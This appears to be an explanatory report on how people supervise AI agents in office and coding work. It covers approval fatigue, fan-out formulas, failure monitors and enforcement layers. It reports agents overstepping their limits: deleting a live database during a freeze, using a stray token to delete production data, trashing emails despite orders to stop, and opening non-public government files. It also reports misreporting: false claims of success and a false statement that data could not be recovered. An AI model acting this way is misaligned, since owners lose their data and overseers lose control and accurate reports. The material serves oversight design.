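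The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to office work because nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times in one task. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which the mailbox agent sends routinely. If it made four lookups for every reply it sent, 20% of its tool calls would be irreversible.

Claude also grouped the reasons why work stopped in Claude Code. These were the most common:

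| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step by hand | 7% |
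| To have the user approve an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A protocol could use these questions, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary ones or stop at the wrong moments.

### Do experienced users monitor actively?

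Anthropic thinks auto-approval and interruptions both rise with experience because new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, we would expect them to interrupt less. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

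But interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention. Users who must approve each action can object by refusing it, but with auto-approval they can object during a turn only by interrupting. Interruptions may therefore have replaced refusals, and total objections could have fallen.

Many interruptions also don't require the user to have followed the work, because anyone can notice that an agent is slow or stuck. Users supplied context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. If that share also holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns. The other turns may have needed neither, or users may have missed the mistakes in them.

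The most experienced users may have been different from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the results appeared in mid-February 2026, so a person needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. These users may always have been more willing to let an agent run and quicker to interrupt it. They may also have given it harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic raises.

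Developers don't seem to monitor agents closely either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 people who regularly used coding agents at work. They rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative while it worked. Some became suspicious when a run took unusually long. The researchers suggest that watching seemed unnecessary because people gave the agents small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 people worked for the same company as the researchers, so habits may differ elsewhere or have changed since.

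Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When Claude rated a user as an expert in the task, each instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. The greater volume makes it less likely that experts read all of the output.

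When sessions showed clear signs of failure, such as an error message or a failed test, 15% of those run by experts ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those run by novices. This doesn't prove that experts watch more closely, because the model that rated expertise treated correcting Claude as a sign of expertise. Expertise in a task is also different from long use of an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Python skill was associated with finding silent defects, but experience with agents wasn't.

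Experienced users clearly still intervene, but nobody has shown that they catch more of the mistakes. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data show that many people stop approving each action once they can, but not how many harmful actions those people would have refused. In Yan's comparison, people who approved every action blocked the most overreach.

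Any such change may also be less safe in office work than in software development. As Anthropic points out, people can test and compare software before they release it. But no test suite will catch a polite, well-written reply sent to the wrong customer.

### What people say about their own attention

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Many of the answers describe approval fatigue.

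| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| I pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

More people said they pay close attention than said they read the requests carefully. Respondents probably overstated how careful they are, as the researchers note for the question about becoming less careful. Time pressure also affects review. One practitioner with three hours left before a deadline described reading nothing, running a test at the end and releasing the code.

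Of the practitioners surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, which gives Anthropic's interpretation some support. But 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Many evidently combine these methods, since the shares add up to more than 100%. Most said they pay more attention to important or risky work, and 31.8% said they pay less once an agent has proved reliable.

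*Let the Agent Do It?* also cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, since even the attentive reviewer in the illustration with 300 drafts approved 91%. The survey answers are better evidence of fatigue because people say they have become less careful.

But 76.6% of them still look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This should help them catch a mistaken proposal to delete a customer record. It helps less with the change of address for the wrong customer, which is expected and looks like the 50 correct changes before it.

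The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described four shortcuts for reviewing finished work. Each has a counterpart in the mailbox:

| Shortcut | How the shift lead might use it |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | She liked the morning's plan, so she approves the replies |
| Take passed tests as proof that the work is right | The harness found no forbidden recipient, so the reply must be fine |
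| Skim for anything odd | She reads the first line and the amount |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | She doesn't know the tax rule it cites, so she assumes it does |

The researchers describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and some are reasonable for work that is easy to correct. For replies to customers, the most worrying shortcut is trusting the agent on unfamiliar matters, because the reviewer stops checking where she is least able to spot a mistake. If a reply cites a tax rule, the harness could send it to someone in accounts to review instead.

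Developers also complained that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts. If the shift lead asks for a friendlier opening, the harness should mark every difference between the two drafts, including an amount that changed from €35 to €53.

Approval fatigue affects standing rules too. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or time pressure rather than a considered preference. If software proposes rules from past decisions, as Yan suggested, somebody should first check that those decisions were right.

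## How many agents can one person supervise, and when should an agent ask for help?

So far the shift lead has supervised only one agent. If it does well, the company will probably add others, perhaps one each for orders, returns and suppliers' mail, and she will have to divide her attention among them. Robotics researchers faced this problem earlier, and they call the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out.

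### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long a person needs to put it back on track. (They speak of interaction effort, which in most cases comes down to time.) One robot takes up a share $IT/(NT+IT)$ of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

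$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose each office agent works acceptably for 12 minutes and then needs the shift lead for three minutes. The formula gives 12/3 + 1, or five agents, but spending three minutes with each would fill every 15-minute cycle and leave her no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies which found that performance suffers significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit she could manage only three agents.

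Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time ($WT$), because an agent that needs help rarely gets it at once:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each agent waits two minutes for the supervisor's attention, the result is 12/5 + 1 = 3.4, or about three agents. This is meant as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many agents a person will manage.

An agent may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Delays in noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds, and time in queues averaged 35 seconds. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise (the fan-out) by 36% to 67% in the busier scenario, depending on the display. The smallest reduction was with management by exception, which gave the operator 30 seconds to veto an action.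 Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain.

If the shift lead's two minutes divided in the same proportion, a signal she always noticed immediately would cut the wait to about 14 seconds. The formula would then give 4.7 agents instead of 3.4, even though the agents had not improved.

### Where the formula fails for office agents

The formula assumes that the agents are alike, that they don't affect one another, and that somebody can tell when one stops working acceptably. An operator can see when a robot is stuck behind a rock, but an agent that quotes the wrong customer's invoice carries on to the next message. The shift lead would count the time after that mistake as neglect time, so a company that measures how long its agents run before she steps in will overestimate neglect time. The company has to check a sample of finished work instead.

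Requests also tend to arrive together. For example, an out-of-date price list could stop every agent at once. If three agents ask at the same time and each request takes the shift lead three minutes, they wait zero, three and six minutes, an average of three. The formula then gives exactly three agents. With five agents, the average wait is six minutes and the formula gives 2.3, so the shift lead couldn't keep up with five.

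Interaction time also grows with the number of agents. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. If each interaction takes four minutes instead of three, one person can supervise four agents instead of the original five, even without any waiting.

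Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by letting simulated robots run alone until they got stuck or reached their goal. This gave estimates that were too high, partly because real users redirected robots early or gave them shorter goals that they trusted the robots to reach. A trial that measures only how long an office agent can run unattended could mislead a company in the same way.

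A high fan-out isn't necessarily good, either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. An office agent that answers one message an hour needs very little supervision, so the company should count correctly finished cases rather than agents.

When there are too many agents, they may act faster than people can review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any particular failure. Many organisations still let their agents take only a few steps at a time. In a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention.

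### Experiments with several software agents

There are few experiments on people who supervise several software agents at once. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people ran three tasks at a time, but the researchers didn't vary the number of tasks. The most direct evidence comes from programming.

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own organisation, Microsoft. Most ran between two and four coding sessions at once, and eight usually ran three. The participants missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, lost track of which session was doing what, and found it hard to resume a task after an interruption.

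The researchers then built a tool with a planning screen, a log for each agent and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. Fourteen preferred it to their usual set-up. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent.

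Keeping up with more agents is therefore different from checking them well. The dashboard could help the shift lead notice that the returns agent has stopped, but she would still have to judge whether its proposed refund is right. The experiment tested only the whole tool, so we can't tell which part helped. For office work, Long and colleagues cite DoubleAgents, a system for organising events. In three one-week deployments, its support for monitoring agents reduced the effort of review.

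How much of an agent's work a person has to review depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same reliability required human review of 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. At 300 replies a day, that would be 118 or 89 reviews, a difference of about an hour if each review takes two minutes. A likely reason is that the second system's doubtful results were easier to identify.

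### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent can learn when to ask for help from the moments when people intervened. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 400 web sessions in which 20 people worked with an agent. People took about a third of the more than 4,200 actions. They stepped in to correct mistakes, to take over on pages the agent couldn't handle, and to add preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.

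The 20 people fell into four groups. Some rarely intervened, some intervened often, some made short corrections and handed the task back, and some stepped in late and finished the task themselves.

Guo and colleagues trained two language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would intervene. They report an improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% over the same models without training, which is in percentage points of accuracy. It looks less impressive beside two trivial rules:

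| Predictor | Correct over all steps | F1 score for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 85.3% | 0.302 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if the model predicts most interventions and most of the interventions it predicts actually happen. The trained model was no more accurate overall than a rule that never asks, because people intervened at only about one step in seven. Its F1 score for predicting interventions was slightly higher than that of a rule that always asks.

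The researchers also added a trained model to a web agent, so that it asked only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher, on average, than an earlier group had rated the version without predictions. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier version, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

A more basic problem is that such a model learns when people do intervene, which may not be when they should. If the shift lead has never noticed a reply with the wrong customer's invoice, her record contains no intervention for that error. The researchers had to exclude the most hands-off users from training because those users never intervened. An agent that adapted fully to such a user would never ask her anything. Prediction therefore seems better suited to preferences, such as the tone of a reply, than to deciding when a harmful action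 needs approval.

### Alarms with a limit on false alarms

Relying instead on an agent to report its own difficulties can work badly. In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), a capable screen-operating agent failed 71 of 361 desktop tasks. It claimed success in 64 of those failures and never used its option to declare a failure. In one failed run, the model wrote "I've been going in circles" before reporting that it was done. Even an agent that often asks about unclear requests, as Anthropic's Claude does on complex tasks, may fail to recognise a bad result.

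CURA is a separate monitor that watches how the agent behaves:

1. It gives each step a risk score $S_t$ based on six signals, including the amount of text the model writes, phrases such as "not working", and how much the next screen differs from what usually follows in successful runs.
2. It keeps a running total, $W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$. Ordinary steps pull the total back towards zero, while a series of odd steps pushes it up.
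3. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Kumar and colleagues set the monitor's alarm threshold using successful runs they had reserved for this. The user chooses a limit, such as 10%, and the method guarantees with 95% confidence that at most 10% of successful runs will set off an alarm. It doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures.

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures caught | Typical warning before the run ended |
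|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

With the 10% limit, 41% of failures were caught in a stricter test on separate data. An alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34%, so a company could start with that and catch only somewhat fewer failures.

The guarantee also holds only while successful runs resemble those used to set the threshold. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. A company would have to set the threshold again whenever it changed the agent's model, and perhaps whenever the agent began receiving a different kind of mail.

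The monitor did best on long tasks across several applications, where it caught 61% of failures. It caught 22% in the browser and none in document editing, because those failures were usually quick and looked normal. A reply to the wrong customer would probably also be quick and look normal.

Even with the 42.3% rate, most alarms in the mailbox would be false. If six of 300 replies are wrong, the monitor would catch two or three of them and raise about 19 false alarms. About one alarm in nine would be correct, compared with about six in ten in the experiment, where the agent failed far more often. Reviewing the roughly 22 flagged replies would take the shift lead about 45 minutes, instead of ten hours for all 300, but three or four wrong replies would go out unless something else caught them.

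The value of an alarm depends on what happens after it. Halting every flagged run, at a slightly different threshold, would have cut the agent's task completion rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. Kumar and colleagues also used alarms to bring in a stronger model during a run. Of 70 tasks that had failed before, this fixed 23 and used the stronger model on only 38. Having the stronger model plan all 70 from the start also fixed 23. The alarms therefore cut the number of tasks involving the stronger model by about half, though the two approaches used it in different ways.

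### Pointing out choices the agent didn't mention

An alarm about odd behaviour tells the shift lead to look, but not what to look at. Sun and colleagues tested monitors with a more specific job: to find a consequential choice that the agent made without telling the user, and to show the evidence for it. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers software engineering and has three parts with 100 examples each:

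- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted conditions from a task description, and the monitor has to find where the code settles those points anyway.
- **Silent changes.** They changed what a program does in ways that its existing tests don't catch, and the monitor has to find where it departs from the description.
- **Real sessions.** They cut off recordings of people working with coding agents just before the user objected to something, and the monitor has to find the choice behind the objection.

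Eight language models, given the full record of a real session, pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Sun and colleagues organised the record into groups, each linking what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. All eight models improved, and the best reached 61%. Without this grouping, the average for three of the models fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest.

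These figures don't count false alarms, and a monitor may find the right evidence without identifying why the choice matters. The real sessions include only choices that a user objected to, so they have the same weakness as the data on interventions. The other two parts avoid this weakness because the researchers knew what they had deleted or changed.

In the mailbox example, such a monitor might report: "Two customers match this name. The agent chose the one in Leeds." CURA could easily miss that choice, because looking up a name and picking a record is ordinary behaviour. The company doesn't need a language model to catch this, though, because its approval rules already make the agent wait if two customers match.

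A good warning doesn't ensure that people will make the right decision. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### What a handover should contain

When an agent does ask, the shift lead has to take over a task that she may not have followed. A handover is the passing of a task from agent to person or back, with the information needed to continue it. For the customer who has moved house, it could look like this:

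| Part of the handover | Example |
|---|---|
| What was done | Sent the standard confirmation that her message had arrived. Found two customers with her name, in Leeds and in York. Drafted a reply about the invoice. |
| What is pending | The change of address and the reply. |
| What was assumed | The sender is the customer in Leeds, because only that customer received an invoice this month. |
| What can still be undone | The confirmation can't be recalled. Nothing has changed on either record. Once the reply goes out, it can't be recalled either. |
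| When an answer is needed | By 3 p.m., because a parcel leaves at 4 p.m. Without an answer, both actions stay on hold and the harness alerts the second reviewer. |

The agent should ask its question first: "Is this the customer in Leeds or the one in York?" The reason for its assumption is useful because the shift lead can check it. If the customer in York also received an invoice this month, the reason doesn't hold.

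The harness should use its own log and the database to fill in what was done and what can be undone. In CURA's tests, 61 of the 64 false claims of success mentioned no obstacle, so an agent's own summary could leave out what she needs. The message, the invoice and both records should be one click away. For coding agents, Long and colleagues similarly recommend overviews that lead easily to the underlying evidence.

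A good handover could also let her supervise more agents. If it shortened each interaction from three minutes to two and waiting stayed at two minutes, the formula would give 12/4 + 1, or four agents instead of about three. That saving is only an illustration, because the ParallelPilot experiment did not test summaries separately from the rest of the tool.

When the shift lead hands the task back to the agent, she should record her answer, anything she changed herself, and whether the answer applies only to this message or also to later ones. Before the agent continues, the harness should fetch the customer's record again so that the agent doesn't overwrite her changes.

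## What went wrong when agents acted on live mailboxes and databases?

A handover works only if the agent stops and asks for help. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted live data without asking anyone. In June 2026, another agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the government found out almost three months later.

Most of the evidence on the deletions comes from the people who lost the data, although two of the companies involved confirmed important parts of their accounts. News reports also quote the agents' explanations, which aren't evidence of the cause. When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model writes a plausible answer from the text of the conversation, including the user's accusation. The answer may be right, but somebody has to check it against the logs. We also can't tell from four incidents how often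 agents fail, since many companies would probably not disclose such a mistake.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, used an agent called OpenClaw that ran on a computer at her home or office and took instructions by chat. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her main inbox, and told it not to act until she said so.

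The agent could act on Yue's email as well as make suggestions. Her screenshot, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described on his blog, shows it running commands that searched her Gmail account and moved messages to the trash. A comment in one command described the "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

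Yue noticed because the commands appeared in the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended all the agent's processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports how she stopped it, but not whether she got the emails back. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she could probably have restored them.

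Yue thinks the size of the inbox caused the problem. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, including the emails an agent reads. When a session grows too long, the harness compresses the earlier part, a step called compaction. Yue believes her instruction to wait got lost in this step. TechBriefly wrote that the agent ignored her instruction, but if Yue is right, the model no longer had it. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which presumably never reached the limit.

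This diagnosis is from the agent's owner, Yue, who was not sure of it. When another user suggested that OpenClaw's settings might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find, but that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet.

Compaction also doesn't easily explain why her orders to stop failed, because they were the newest messages in the conversation. The harness may have held them back until the current commands had finished. Another comment in the screenshot was about looping until everything old had gone. If the command contained that loop, it ran on the computer without further calls to the model, so no message to the model could have interrupted it. Ending the process worked because it didn't depend on the model.

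Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. That rule is only text for the model to follow, like the instruction that had just failed.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, there were eleven warnings in capital letters.

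The agent had direct access to the live database because the app used a single database for both development and real data. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for not realising this. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. The number of warnings and the course of the conversation come from Lemkin's account.

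By the time Lemkin questioned the agent, it had finished the deletion. When he asked about recovery, the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases. Both claims were false. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

Replit agrees with him on this point. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis said that checkpoints, saved copies of a project, had reversed the deletion, and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still described a deletion without rollback after the data had been restored.

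According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also explained the deletion by writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and it rated the damage at 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked. Lemkin could check what the agent had told him about recovery, which was wrong. Its claim to have panicked deserves even less weight because nobody can check it.

Replit began separating development databases from live ones and restricted the agent to the development side by default. It also announced a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything, and had the agent search Replit's documentation before answering questions about recovery. Replit's current guide, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, describes checkpoints that include connected databases.

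SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the loss, but doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze. The doubt seems fair, because a planning mode keeps a conversation from turning into changes, while a freeze is meant to block changes from every mode until it is lifted.

### The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

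The agent was working under written safety rules. In its reply after the deletion, it quoted one against running destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Crane treats the deletion as a violation of this rule, and it clearly went against the rule's purpose. But the agent deleted the data through the programming interface of Railway, the company's hosting provider. Because the quoted rule mentions only git commands, a model could follow its exact wording and still delete a database this way.

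When the agent found that its login details didn't match, it looked for others and found a Railway access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single request that deleted the volume (the storage unit) holding the live database. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds. Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the interface carried out such requests immediately, with no way to undo them. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

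Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but again the agent's action had already finished. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane's company restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane published his account just over 30 hours after the deletion, when he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Railway published its account later, with more information, but both sides had an interest in how the incident was portrayed.

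| Question | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| What was the token for? | PocketOS created it to manage web domains and received no warning that it could delete data | The token covered the whole account, and Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious |
| Could PocketOS have limited the token? | No, every token has full powers | Yes, to a single workspace or project |
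| What happened to the backups? | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps separate copies at another site |
| Did the data come back? | Not known at the time of writing | Yes, all of it |

The two accounts agree that the token could do far more than PocketOS needed and that one request was enough to use that power, which are the points that matter most for a protocol. A login check doesn't protect a system when the agent has somebody's valid login. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the request unauthenticated, but Railway says it carried a valid token and passed the normal check.

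Crane calls the agent's reply a confession and treats it as proof. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. That explanation fits the events, but so do others, such as the model never having considered which environment the volume belonged to. The request itself is much better evidence, because it shows what the agent did, whatever its reasons were.

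Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours as well, delays the deletion of backups, and says it will make the scope of each token clearer. The delay can also confuse users. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes how a Railway customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still on the list, concluded that the commands had failed, and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same mistake, and perhaps try a more drastic command next. A service that delays deletion should therefore report that the deletion is pending and when it will take effect.

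### The Medicare portal case

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent retrieved public and non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked some of the safeguards that the company's public models usually have.

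Nobody at the agency noticed, and OpenAI recorded the incident only weeks later. The following dates come mainly from documents that the Australian government released to parliament on 23 November, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
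| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Australia announces the incident | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, long after the agent had finished and too late to interrupt its access. The company emailed the agency 83 days after the incident. It had documented what happened within 54 days, then took at least 29 more to tell the agency.

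Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the wait for notification. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Faster detection on either side would have helped, but the 29-day wait is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the access.

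OpenAI's choice of address caused further delay. It wrote to an inbox where members of the public report security weaknesses, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep. The news then didn't reach the prime minister's office until the ninth day. A direct call to the agency's head of security might have shortened both delays, although staff would still have had to check the claim.

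OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated statistics, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. These were early statements from the two parties involved, made while the Australian Signals Directorate was helping with a forensic investigation. Nobody can make a file secret again after an outsider has read it, so recovery meant finding out what the agent had seen and fixing the weakness.

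The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age reports that the case also strengthened the government's argument for a law on AI safety in 2027.

### Which part of the protocol was missing?

Several things went wrong in each incident. The table gives our own judgement of which missing safeguards mattered most.

| Incident | Most important missing part | What else went wrong |
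|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | An enforced approval gate: the commands ran without waiting for Yue | The stop from her phone didn't work |
| Replit | Limited access: the agent could change live data during development | Nothing enforced the freeze, and the agent gave false information about recovery |
| PocketOS | Limited access: the agent could use a token for the whole account | The hosting firm's interface had no gate and no time to undo a deletion |
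| Medicare portal | A duty to report, with a deadline and a named contact | Neither side detected the access at the time |

A working stop would clearly have helped only Yue, who had several minutes to use it. Nine seconds is too short for anybody to read a message, understand it and react. Lemkin also learned of the deletion after it had happened. A company should therefore rely on a stop for deletions only if the harness or the database delays the action long enough for a person to see it.

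Limited access would have protected all three owners, whatever the model remembered, guessed or decided. Yue wanted suggestions, so her agent needed permission to read her mail but not to delete it. Once she wanted the agent to carry out her choices, she would have had to grant it more access, and only an enforced approval step could then have blocked actions she hadn't approved. Lemkin's and Crane's agents didn't need access to live data for the work they were doing.

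Recovery limited the damage in the Replit and PocketOS cases, but a recovery system is of little use to an owner who doesn't know about it. Lemkin nearly gave up because he believed the agent, and Crane spent a day reconstructing bookings while he waited for an answer from Railway. Each company should find out from its provider beforehand who can restore its data, how long that takes and how recent the copy will be. It should also try a restoration itself rather than ask the agent.

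The example protocol for the customer mailbox avoids some of these failures by leaving deletions to the records owner. That protects the database only if the agent's account can't delete records and nobody has left a more powerful token where the agent can find it. The protocol also lets anyone on the team pause the agent, but a pause button that sends a chat message could fail as Yue's messages did. The button has to stop the harness, and someone should test it from a phone while the agent is busy.

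The example protocol doesn't cover reporting. If the agent sends one customer's invoice to another, the shift lead may notice and apologise to the recipient, but nobody tells the customer whose details were disclosed. The company could require the shift lead to tell the records owner the same day, and make the records owner responsible for telling the affected customer and deciding who else must know. If the agent has accessed another organisation's system, the company also needs to tell that organisation, preferably by calling a named person rather than emailing a general inbox.

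## How can a protocol be enforced when the agent forgets or ignores it?

A company can enforce a protocol by putting its rules in software that the agent can't change, such as the harness or the database. The rules then apply whatever the model does, provided that every way of taking the actions they cover goes through that software. Rules that are only in the agent's instructions depend on the model still having the text and acting on it.

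Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, mostly from users of coding agents. In 38 of the reports, the agent had ignored an instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context when the harness compacted a long session, which is what Yue suspects happened with her inbox. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context. People rarely post about an agent that behaved, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. Some instructions also work against a protocol. Sanko and Tian found lines in shared skills that tell agents to proceed without asking.

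Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce how often the agent attempts something it shouldn't. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's capabilities. It also distinguishes an effective gate, which stops a rejected action, from a review that records the rejection but leaves the agent able to act. A company can check which one it has by rejecting a harmless test action and seeing whether it happens anyway.

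### One deletion, layer by layer

Suppose the mailbox agent's instructions allow it only to propose deletions, and that this line drops out during a long session. A customer in Leeds then asks the company to close her account. The agent finds the customer in York with the same name and requests the deletion of that record. Eight layers could stop the deletion or limit the damage:

| Layer | How it could help | What it misses |
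|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials | The database refuses, because the agent's account can't delete records | A deletion with another token that the agent finds; an update that blanks every field |
| Standing rule in the harness | "Never" for deletions blocks the call | A deletion through a tool that the rule doesn't cover |
| Automated reviewer | It blocks the call because no employee asked for a deletion | A permitted kind of action on the wrong record |
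| Human approval | The records owner notices that the customer lives in York | Anything the request doesn't show, or the owner doesn't read |
| The database's own checks | It refuses to delete a customer with an unpaid invoice | A customer who has paid |
| Delay or recycle bin | The records owner restores the record | A mistake that nobody notices in time |
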